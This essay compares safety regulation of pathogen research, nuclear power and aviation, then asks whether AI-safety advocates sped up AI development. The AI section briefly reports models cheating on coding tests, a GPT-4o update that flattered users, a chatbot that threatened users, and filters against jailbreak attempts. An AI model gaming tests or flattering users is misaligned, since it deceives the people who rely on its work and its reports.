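NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA within a few years, as evidence of its safety accumulated. American rules on dangerous pathogens have mostly become stricter since 2001, usually after an attack or accident frightened the public. Some of these rules raised the cost of studying a whole group of organisms, while others stopped particular kinds of experiment.

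### Security rules after the anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI asked for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, but the government had registered only those that had sent or received it since 1997. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the two laws that filled this gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess a dangerous biological agent without a peaceful purpose such as research. It also barred some people, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction, from handling the agents on an official list. A June 2002 law required laboratories to register the listed agents they held, put their staff through background checks and accept inspections.

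The listed agents, which officials call "select agents", include the anthrax and plague bacteria and the Ebola virus. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities to work with them. Security rules were at first equally strict for every agent, and scientists complained that they hampered research on the less dangerous ones. After a presidential order in 2010, officials reserved the strictest measures for 13 agents.

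These laws made the organisms harder to obtain and more expensive to keep, but they did not ban any line of legitimate research or stop anyone from publishing.

### Anthrax and Ebola research before and after the rules

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list. The figures for papers per million dollars of American funding come from CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010), and the last column follows from them:

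| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not listed) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that the cost of research on listed agents rose two- to fivefold. Papers on *Klebsiella*, the control organism, also became more expensive, so the new laws can't explain the whole increase. Dividing by the rise for *Klebsiella* leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola, although a single control organism is weak support for such a correction.

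Yet both fields had more papers a year, more researchers and more newcomers after 2002, because the government responded to the anthrax letters with money as well as rules. A field's output rises whenever its funding grows faster than the number of papers per dollar falls. For example, if anthrax research had received $1 million a year before 2002 and $10 million a year afterwards, its output at the measured rates would have risen from 17 papers a year to 30, even though each dollar produced less than a fifth as many papers.

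If productivity had fallen only as much as it did for *Klebsiella*, the same $10 million would have produced about 111 papers. But the rules may not account for all the missing papers. A sudden increase in funding can lower productivity by itself, since new laboratories take time to build and the extra grants may go to weaker projects.

Morse, who had helped draw up the original list of agents, raised further objections. Dias and colleagues could not match grants to particular papers, and they did not allow for changes in the kind of research or for the rising price of laboratory animals. If more of the money went to animal studies in high-security laboratories, each paper would have cost more even without the new laws. Morse also pointed out that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants, but that should have affected *Klebsiella* research too.

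Scientists' accounts leave little doubt that the rules slowed some research and diverted money from it. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that some researchers said the paperwork doubled the time their work took. Money for experiments went to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a US Army virologist, said that getting clearance for the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months just to enter the laboratory where they would train for it. Her laboratory also had to follow separate army rules, so her experience may be worse than most.

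The effects on collaboration were mixed. More organisations took part in anthrax and Ebola research after 2002, and they worked together more. The feared concentration of research in a few "gatekeeper" institutions did not happen. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that the US Army became much more collaborative. Joint papers by American and foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They decreased for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, even though that work was less dangerous. American scientists dropped some foreign partners and worked more closely with others.

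Authors also left research on listed agents at a higher rate, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Unlike the new users of engineered mice, the newcomers to anthrax and Ebola research arrived even though access had become harder. They probably came because of the money, and many did not stay.

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman argued that the rules might leave society more vulnerable by hindering work on vaccines and treatments. They also noted that anyone with some training could isolate many of the listed agents from nature. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but without similar records from before the laws, nobody can tell how many thefts the laws prevented. In one survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

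### The bird-flu pause of 2012

In late 2011, two research groups wanted to publish studies in which they had made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how a government advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out some details. In March 2012 the board reversed this advice, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other.

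By then 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both groups, had agreed to pause for 60 days any research that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, and any experiments with live viruses that already did. Other flu research could continue. The pause ended up lasting a year. When three of the leading researchers called for the work to resume, they said their conditions for resuming had been met in some countries and nearly met in others.

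The signatories came from several countries, so a group that wanted to carry on could not just rely on colleagues abroad. But some laboratories could restart before others because countries finished their rules at different times. In the United States, the health department issued its rules in February 2013. It would fund such experiments only if they addressed an important public health question that no safer method could answer, and only if the virus could arise naturally. Epstein considers the second condition the most important, because creating a pathogen that would otherwise never exist adds a danger without helping anyone prepare for a real disease.

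### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014, government laboratories reported a series of safety failures, including shipments of live anthrax that should have been inactivated. None involved making a virus more dangerous, but they showed that even leading laboratories made serious mistakes. On October 17, the White House paused federal funding for some "gain-of-function" research. Biologists use that term for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but the pause applied only to projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.

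Agencies could make exceptions for work that was "urgently necessary" to protect public health or national security, and flu surveillance generally continued. According to TheBlaze (2017), citing The New York Times, the pause halted 21 projects, and ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS, received exceptions. Officials seem to have thought almost half of the halted projects were too important to wait.

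Scientific American reported in October 2014 that the experts reviewing the policy expected to finish within a year, but the pause lasted 38 months. When it ended in December 2017, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird-flu groups, told CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that his team would propose experiments it had been unable to do. During the pause, the team had studied bird flu's adaptation to mammals without using live virus, so only one stage of its research was delayed.

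Few of the projects frozen in 2014 came back under the new rules. Epstein counts four proposals that went through the health department's new review in about seven years. Two came from the frozen projects, and reviewers approved both with changes. The department funded only the less risky parts of a third proposal and rejected the fourth. The remaining frozen projects may have ended, changed or fallen outside the new definition.

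The review may also have missed most of the relevant work. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or risky projects were going ahead without review. If the second explanation is right, the rules slowed the risky work less than the small number of approvals suggests.

The pause covered only federal money, so privately funded laboratories and foreign governments could continue. NIH decided that a coronavirus project it supported at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China fell outside the pause, although it told the researchers to stop and report back if they got certain results. Critics later argued that the pause should have covered this project. The project continued abroad, but it had not moved there to escape the rules. The number of halted American projects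 doesn't show how much work foreign laboratories took over.

### Whether the stopped work mattered

Supporters of the research, including the leaders of both bird-flu groups, argued in 2014 that it was essential and that nobody could reliably weigh its benefits in advance, because the results were often unexpected. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, told CIDRAP that colleagues had faced uncertainty and spent a lot of time justifying their work. He said it was unknown whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field.

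Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, doubted that the experiments would have helped much. A dangerous experiment may be the only way to learn whether a particular strain could easily start spreading between mammals, but he did not think the answer was very useful because every strain in nature is different. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University said experts seriously disagreed about whether such projects helped people who monitor real outbreaks.

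Lipsitch's argument is convincing against experiments meant to predict the next pandemic strain, but weaker against research on the general ways viruses adapt, because its findings might apply to many strains. To measure how much the pause set back research, someone would need to compare the halted laboratories with similar ones that kept working, as Williams did with genes. The project counts show that the pause was small compared with virology as a whole, but not whether one of the halted projects would have led to a better vaccine.

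### The executive order of May 2025

A stricter American policy on dangerous pathogens was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, and universities had prepared for it. The day before, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and in other countries without adequate oversight. It suspended funding for such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready.

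The order also made it harder to move work abroad. Institutions that receive federal life-science grants must certify that they take no part in foreign research that breaks the rules. Violators can lose their current funding and become ineligible for new grants for up to five years.

The order covers far more than the 2014 pause did. It applies to research on any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease, if the research could have serious consequences for society and might, for example, make the agent resistant to treatment. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute listed projects that might fit the definition and then removed those they judged not dangerous. A senior NIH official ordered them to submit the full list for suspension, including the projects they had removed, according to an NIH statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered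 for Pause*.

The government suspended 40 projects in 2025, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial"). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some studied antibodies. The 2014 pause targeted viruses that might cause a pandemic, but much of the work stopped in 2025 carried no obvious pandemic risk, so the 2025 suspension is more likely to have slowed ordinary medical research.

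The new policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late, and the 40 projects remained suspended. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work that could help pathogens spread or evade the immune system. A government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products and was due to take effect in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

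The health department welcomed the policy, which states that the possible benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks. The American Society for Microbiology said the banned categories were so broad that the country would be less able to respond to outbreaks. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Even Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter rules, said it was so unclear how the policy would work in practice that it could prove either too loose or too strict. Vague rules can slow a field more than intended, because a scientist who risks five years without grants has reason to avoid any work that might be banned.

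In October 2026, NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but banned it from searching for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers told reporters that the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

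## Nuclear power and air travel: two industries under strict safety rules

Governments have regulated the safety of nuclear power stations and airliners for more than half a century. From 1980 to 2011, the US nuclear regulator approved no new reactors for construction, while the number of airline passengers worldwide more than quadrupled. Strict rules do not always stop an industry from growing, so their effect must depend on the details of the rules and of the industry.

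### American reactors before and after Three Mile Island

The economist Lucas Davis (2011), in *Prospects for Nuclear Power*, counts 54 American reactors in operation and 197 on order by 1974. Orders then collapsed, and the reactors that companies did finish took longer and longer:

| Decade of order | Reactors ordered | Share eventually completed | Average years from order to operation |
|---|---|---|---|
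| 1950s | 6 | 100% | 4.5 |
| 1960s | 88 | 89% | 8.6 |
| 1970s | 155 | 25% | 14.1 |

Researchers usually compare reactors by overnight cost, which is what each kilowatt of capacity would cost if builders finished the plant overnight and paid no interest. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected these costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Using their data, Roger Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American costs rose from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after 1979, in 2010 dollars.

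On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. The accident injured no one, and people nearby received less radiation on average than they normally would in two days. But the public was already nervous. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor close to meltdown, had opened 12 days earlier, according to the Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions*.

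Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, count 94 American reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Companies finished 52 and cancelled 42. According to Pielke, reactors that were under construction then and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before the accident, and their median construction time was 2.2 times as long.

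The accident can't explain that whole difference, because costs were already rising. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reports a 190% cost increase among the 48 reactors finished before the accident. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, also note that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before it. Poberejsky and Gex reply that companies abandoned only three half-built reactors before 1979 but 32 between 1980 and 1984. That increase is striking, though more of the surviving orders had reached construction by then.

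### How much of the cost came from safety rules

American regulators had 21 guides on reactor design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978, according to Pielke. New requirements often applied to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work.

In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) tried to separate safety from other causes of rising construction costs. They divided the cost of a standard plant into 61 categories and found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The reactor design stayed the same. New safety rules raised some of these costs, but so did rework, poor planning and low morale.

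They then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety inspections and procedures that interrupted work on site, and another 30% to design changes. The remaining 40% or so came from workers becoming less productive for other reasons. In one set of interviews, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools, or because crews got in each other's way.

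The 30% figure applies only to the containment building, which accounts for 3–4% of the plant's cost. It may understate the effect of safety. Engineers changed the design partly so that the reactor could cool itself in an emergency, and the new design needed a much thicker steel shell. Productivity fell most sharply between 1979 and 1980, so the response to Three Mile Island may explain some of the remaining 40%.

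Will Davis (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Costs*, cites a study from the early 1970s in which only about 12% of change notices on construction sites came from regulation. But one new fire-protection rule could cost more than dozens of small corrections, so the number of notices does not show how much regulation added to costs.

### Weak demand and high interest rates

Electricity companies had ordered reactors expecting demand to keep growing as it had in the 1960s. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, reports that demand grew 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 and 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982. At the slower rate, demand takes about 27 years to double instead of about ten, so companies no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered.

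By the end of 1982, US utilities had cancelled 100 reactors. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists the reasons they gave, often several for the same plant. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, and regulation to 37, though no company cited regulation as the only reason.

High interest rates did particular damage because reactors take so long to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. If interest is a share $s$ of the total, the total is $1/(1-s)$ times the overnight cost:

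$$\frac{1}{1-0.35} \approx 1.5 \qquad \frac{1}{1-0.65} \approx 2.9$$

Financing would therefore have nearly doubled the final cost even if overnight costs had not changed. Safety rules are partly responsible, because builders who have to redo work to meet them pay interest for longer.

Coal plants offer a rough comparison, since many of the same companies built them. The Office of Technology Assessment found that coal plants due in the 1980s cost about three times as much, after adjusting for inflation, as those finished in 1971. Nuclear costs rose more than fivefold, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 specific to nuclear power. Coal plants also had to meet new pollution rules, so the total effect of regulation on nuclear costs may have been larger than that.

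### South Korea's record

South Korea's first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500 per kilowatt. A pair begun in 1997 cost $1,690 per kilowatt, according to Pielke. The newest plants in the data cost slightly more and took longer, partly because of a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, which summarises the study by Lovering and her co-authors, stresses that a single company designs, builds and runs all of the country's reactors. From 1984 the company repeated one standard design.

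In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) object that the Korean figures come from the company and were not independently audited. This is a good reason to distrust the exact figures. They also note that overnight costs leave out interest. But including interest would make the contrast with the United States larger, because most Korean reactors of that period took less than five years to build, and construction times are harder to disguise than costs.

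Repeating a design does not always keep costs down. France also built standard reactors under a stable regulator, yet its costs rose from $1,000 to $2,300 per kilowatt between the 1970s and 1990s, according to Lucas Davis. Some American builders coped with the new rules. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida, which was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt. Changing the rules during construction probably did more harm than their strictness, and well-managed projects suffered less from the changes.

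### How aviation learns from failure

In 1968–77 an airline passenger had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying on each flight. By 2018–22 the chance was 1 in 13.7 million, according to ScienceAlert, so the risk halved about every nine years. Meanwhile, traffic grew from about 310 million passengers in 1970 to 4 billion in 2017. In *Airline Safety*, Arnold Barnett (2019) counts only seven deaths in 2017, an unusually good year.

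Aviation regulators approve a design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Engineers load the wings to 150% of the greatest force they expect in service, and volunteers must leave a full cabin within 90 seconds using half the exits. After approval, the manufacturer can build hundreds of copies. In the 1970s, American electricity companies had to build a reactor before they could get permission to run it. The owners of the Shoreham plant in New York finished building it, but a dispute over evacuation plans led them to close it in 1989 before they had sold any electricity.

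When an airliner crashes, investigators try to find the causes rather than assign blame, and they publish what they find. After two British Comet jets broke up in 1954, investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly changed the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. The Comet had been the first jet airliner in service, but its maker lost that lead during the four years before a redesigned version carried passengers. Boeing and Douglas could use the findings in their own first jets, so the investigation helped rivals catch up and made the whole industry's aircraft safer.

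Airlines also learn from near misses. In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction near Washington and nearly hit a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake, and all 92 people on board died. In 1976 the government opened a confidential system through which any pilot could report such mistakes. NASA runs it because pilots didn't trust the regulator. The regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent in more than two million reports.

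The nuclear industry had similarly failed to share a warning. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators wrongly reduced the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a warning, but it never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made the same mistake during the accident there 18 months later. AIER (2026) notes that American nuclear companies began to work together on best practice after that accident.

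Poberejsky and Gex report that American reactors produced about 60% of their maximum output until 1985 and 90% by 2000, so the same plants generated about 50% more electricity. Sharing lessons about breakdowns probably made reactors more reliable as well as safer, though competition and new owners also contributed to the increase.

Incident reports help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The aviation regulator already had records of 85 very close encounters between planes and helicopters there in a little over three years.

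### Whether safety created the demand for flying

Leaders of the American aviation industry asked for federal safety rules in the 1920s because they thought too few people would fly without them. Congress agreed in 1926. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and 173,000 in 1929, though government airmail contracts and Charles Lindbergh's Atlantic flight also helped.

A simple calculation supports the industry's reasoning. If flying had been as dangerous in 2017 as it was in 1968–77, about 11,400 of that year's 4 billion passengers would have died, or about 220 every week. Airlines would have struggled to sell that many tickets, and governments might have restricted flying.

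But there is little evidence that further improvements in safety produced most of the growth. Barnett (2019) found that the risk per flight on American airlines fell by 95% between 1994–96 and 2007–15, while their passenger numbers grew by less than half. Traffic grew faster in countries such as China and India, where incomes were rising quickly. Lower fares also attracted passengers after the United States stopped controlling prices in 1978. Safety probably kept fear from limiting demand, but cheaper tickets and higher incomes did more to raise demand. Airlines spent part of their revenue on better aircraft, and new jets in 2014 burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than those of 1968.

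### Whether certification froze aircraft designs

Critics of certification argue that it makes new designs so expensive that manufacturers keep modifying old ones. Regulators first approved Boeing's 737 in 1967, and 50 years later they approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to the same certificate. Boeing wanted pilots to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It added software that could push the nose down when a sensor failed, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rules that favour old designs can therefore make aircraft less safe.

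The critics have a stronger case about small private planes. Many still use engines designed in the 1950s, while owners of home-built aircraft, who face lighter rules, adopted electronic ignition and digital displays earlier. But small-plane makers also faced lawsuits and falling sales, which left them little money for new designs.

Airliners have kept the same basic shape and speed since the 1960s, but manufacturers have greatly improved their engines, materials and controls despite having to certify them. Fuel costs and sonic booms would discourage faster aircraft under any safety rules.

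### Why one accident did more damage to nuclear power

Two months after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, a DC-10 airliner crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. The aviation regulator grounded DC-10s for five weeks, then let them fly again. Three Mile Island killed nobody, but it changed the nuclear industry for decades.

Fear explains part of the difference. Radiation is invisible and can affect people who never agreed to the risk, while passengers choose to fly. Electricity companies could also switch to coal, whereas long-distance travellers had no good substitute for flying.

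A reactor accident can also cost far more than a plane crash. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, or about $166 billion in 2024 terms. The country suspended all 54 of its reactors, and only 12 were running again by February 2024. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but airlines could use other aircraft while regulators kept the MAX grounded.

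An industry can learn more when it builds more units. Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 737s, while companies worldwide have built only about 650 power reactors of all designs. Aircraft makers therefore see far more faults and can spread the cost of a correction over thousands of copies. Airlines can also replace a part during routine maintenance, while a nuclear builder may have to break open finished concrete to fix a fault.

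Long gaps in construction also destroy skills. Pielke reports that inexperienced workers contributed to the cost of Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the only American reactors both started and completed this century. The second unit cost less than the first, so builders could still learn once construction resumed.

### The limited evidence about research

Most of this evidence is about building and using a technology rather than researching it. An aircraft needs certification to carry passengers, but engineers can design and test it before then.

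Poberejsky and Gex offer the most direct evidence on nuclear research. Across 42 countries, patents on obtaining energy from radioactive sources fell from about 250 a year before the Three Mile Island accident to around 30 in 1980, and stayed below 50 for two decades. They argue that companies stopped looking for ideas they no longer expected to sell.

However, patents in the separate categories for reactors and power plants did not fall nearly as sharply. The drop also came suspiciously soon after the accident, since patent offices often take years to grant a patent and many of those issued in 1980 would have come from applications filed before it happened. A change in how offices classified patents could explain part of the fall. Patents on radiation protection nearly tripled around the same time, so some researchers may have moved into safety work instead of leaving the field.

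## The case that worry about AI safety sped AI up

Unusually for an industry, several leading AI companies had founders or early investors who thought the technology might be catastrophic. Some people who worry about AI now think that they and their allies brought the danger closer by starting these companies, inventing a method that made chatbots useful, and convincing others that AI would be enormously powerful.

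### Who founded and funded the labs

DeepMind began in London in 2010. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) traces part of its origin to Yudkowsky, a writer who at first wanted to hasten superhuman AI and later warned that it could kill everyone. He inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, an investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became worried about AI after talking to Yudkowsky for four hours in 2009, and later bought about 1% of DeepMind. Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*).

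Not every backer was motivated by safety. Thiel invested in DeepMind partly because so few people believed in AI at the time, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest any more. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, sold the company to Google in 2014, mainly because Google could supply enough compute.

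OpenAI's origins are better documented because Elon Musk, who helped found it in 2015, later sued the company, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

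*Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Google's Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk was bitter about losing a power struggle. *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

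The emails are better evidence of motive than the testimony, since the founders wrote them before they fell out. But Altman's emails may be less reliable, because he was trying to win over a rich man who already feared AI.

Fear of DeepMind also made OpenAI hurry, much as fear of a German bomb had hurried the Manhattan Project. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would look hopeless beside Google's spending, but the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune (2024). When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to his new staff, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and asked for more urgency.

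Donations could not pay for large models. Altman testified that OpenAI could raise enough money only by becoming a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Its co-founder Bill Gates was the last senior figure there to resist the investment, and he wanted a model that could digest books and answer questions about them. Concern about safety helped start OpenAI, but investors funded its growth because they expected a useful product.

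People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it gave safety too little attention. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, worth $124 million. He welcomed a lab focused on safety but also called it "proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development. By April 2023 he had concluded that his plan to steer AI through investment had failed.

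### Whether others would have built the same systems

Tallinn has since argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found ordinary venture capital without him. He is probably right about Anthropic, whose founders had just helped build GPT-3. But he accepts that critics have a fair point if many people follow the same policy. If every worried investor assumes someone else would pay, together they may fund a company that would otherwise have started later. The argument is also weaker for DeepMind in 2010, when few investors took general AI seriously.

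The most important question is how soon someone else would have built very large language models. The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, argues that no other company would have spent so much on them before ChatGPT. After GPT-3 appeared, Google's head of research, Jeff Dean, could not persuade the company's leaders to pool its computing for one giant model. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received $1 billion for such a vague project. Some critics guess that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

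Google's language model PaLM is evidence against a gap that long. Google published it in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and it was three times the size of GPT-3. Google had the technology but had not turned it into a popular product.

The sizes of earlier models allow a rough estimate of how much sooner OpenAI reached GPT-3's size than someone else would have. In February 2020, a year after GPT-2 came out with 1.5 billion parameters, Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion, about eleven times as many. If models outside OpenAI had kept growing at that rate, one would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in about February 2021, roughly nine months after OpenAI did. But Microsoft and others were partly following GPT-2 and would probably have started later without OpenAI, so nine months is closer to a minimum than a best guess.

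### Human feedback as a safety method and a product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, published an influential version in 2017 with colleagues including Amodei. They wanted a way to train AI towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In one test, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, the robot could do a backflip.

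For a chatbot, people compare two answers, $A$ and $B$, to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts which one people will prefer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

If $A$ scores two points more than $B$, the reward model predicts that people will choose $A$ 88% of the time. The chatbot is then trained to write answers that score highly. A penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour makes it less likely to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

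RLHF turned out to be commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Applying RLHF to a full-size GPT-3 took less than 2% of the compute used in the original training. The smaller model was much better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, although it contained no more knowledge.

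RLHF also gave safety researchers a reason to want larger models, which directly supported faster work on capabilities. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. According to her book, he argued that OpenAI should scale up its models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, while some colleagues preferred to go more gradually.

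### Christiano's defence and his critics' reply

In early 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF. He argued that researchers cannot test harder safety ideas until basic ones work, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also expected slower progress now to lead to more sudden progress later, when people realised what AI could do.

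Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to spending on AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT became popular largely because it was free and easy to use.

The two men made these guesses about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive:

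| Cause | Who made the guess | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–20 | Christiano | a few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1–4 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks by his estimate. He estimated total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano thought might save a week or two. But Habryka guessed that the extra money would speed up powerful AI three to five times as much as typical AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards building such systems. Much of the disagreement comes from this assumption, which neither man had data on.

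Habryka's view gained some support in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot that insulted and threatened users. Some outsiders suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, which would suggest that companies needed RLHF to make a chatbot they could sell. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

Christiano argued persuasively that someone would have adopted RLHF eventually, since it was cheap and customers liked the results. He also conceded that people like him were more open to criticism for having helped train large language models at all. By his account, safety researchers may have sped up AI more by scaling models than by inventing RLHF.

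### Whether newer safety methods improve products

In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. More capable models reliably scored better on many of the tests, including some that measured truthfulness and ethical knowledge. A lab could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a stronger model. Other tests didn't show this pattern, and on tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous. A correlation across models can't show that safety research caused the gains in capability.

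The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is similarly mixed. Some of Anthropic's models had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. In May 2025 the company reported that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely to take such shortcuts than an earlier model. Safety researchers see this behaviour as a worrying sign that a model is pursuing the wrong goal, and customers dislike it because the code doesn't work, so fixing it also makes the product better.

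Human feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. The company had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Methods for blocking misuse mostly make a model more expensive to run. Early in 2025 Anthropic tested filters meant to stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help. The filters cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased compute use by 23.7% and refused slightly more harmless requests. By January 2026 Anthropic had a version that needed much less extra compute and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Such filters don't make a model more capable, but they can speed up its release if the company would otherwise consider it too dangerous to sell.

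### Whether warnings attracted money and people

In a February 3, 2023 tweet that Smoking Robot (2023) quotes, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded and been crucial to the decision to start OpenAI.

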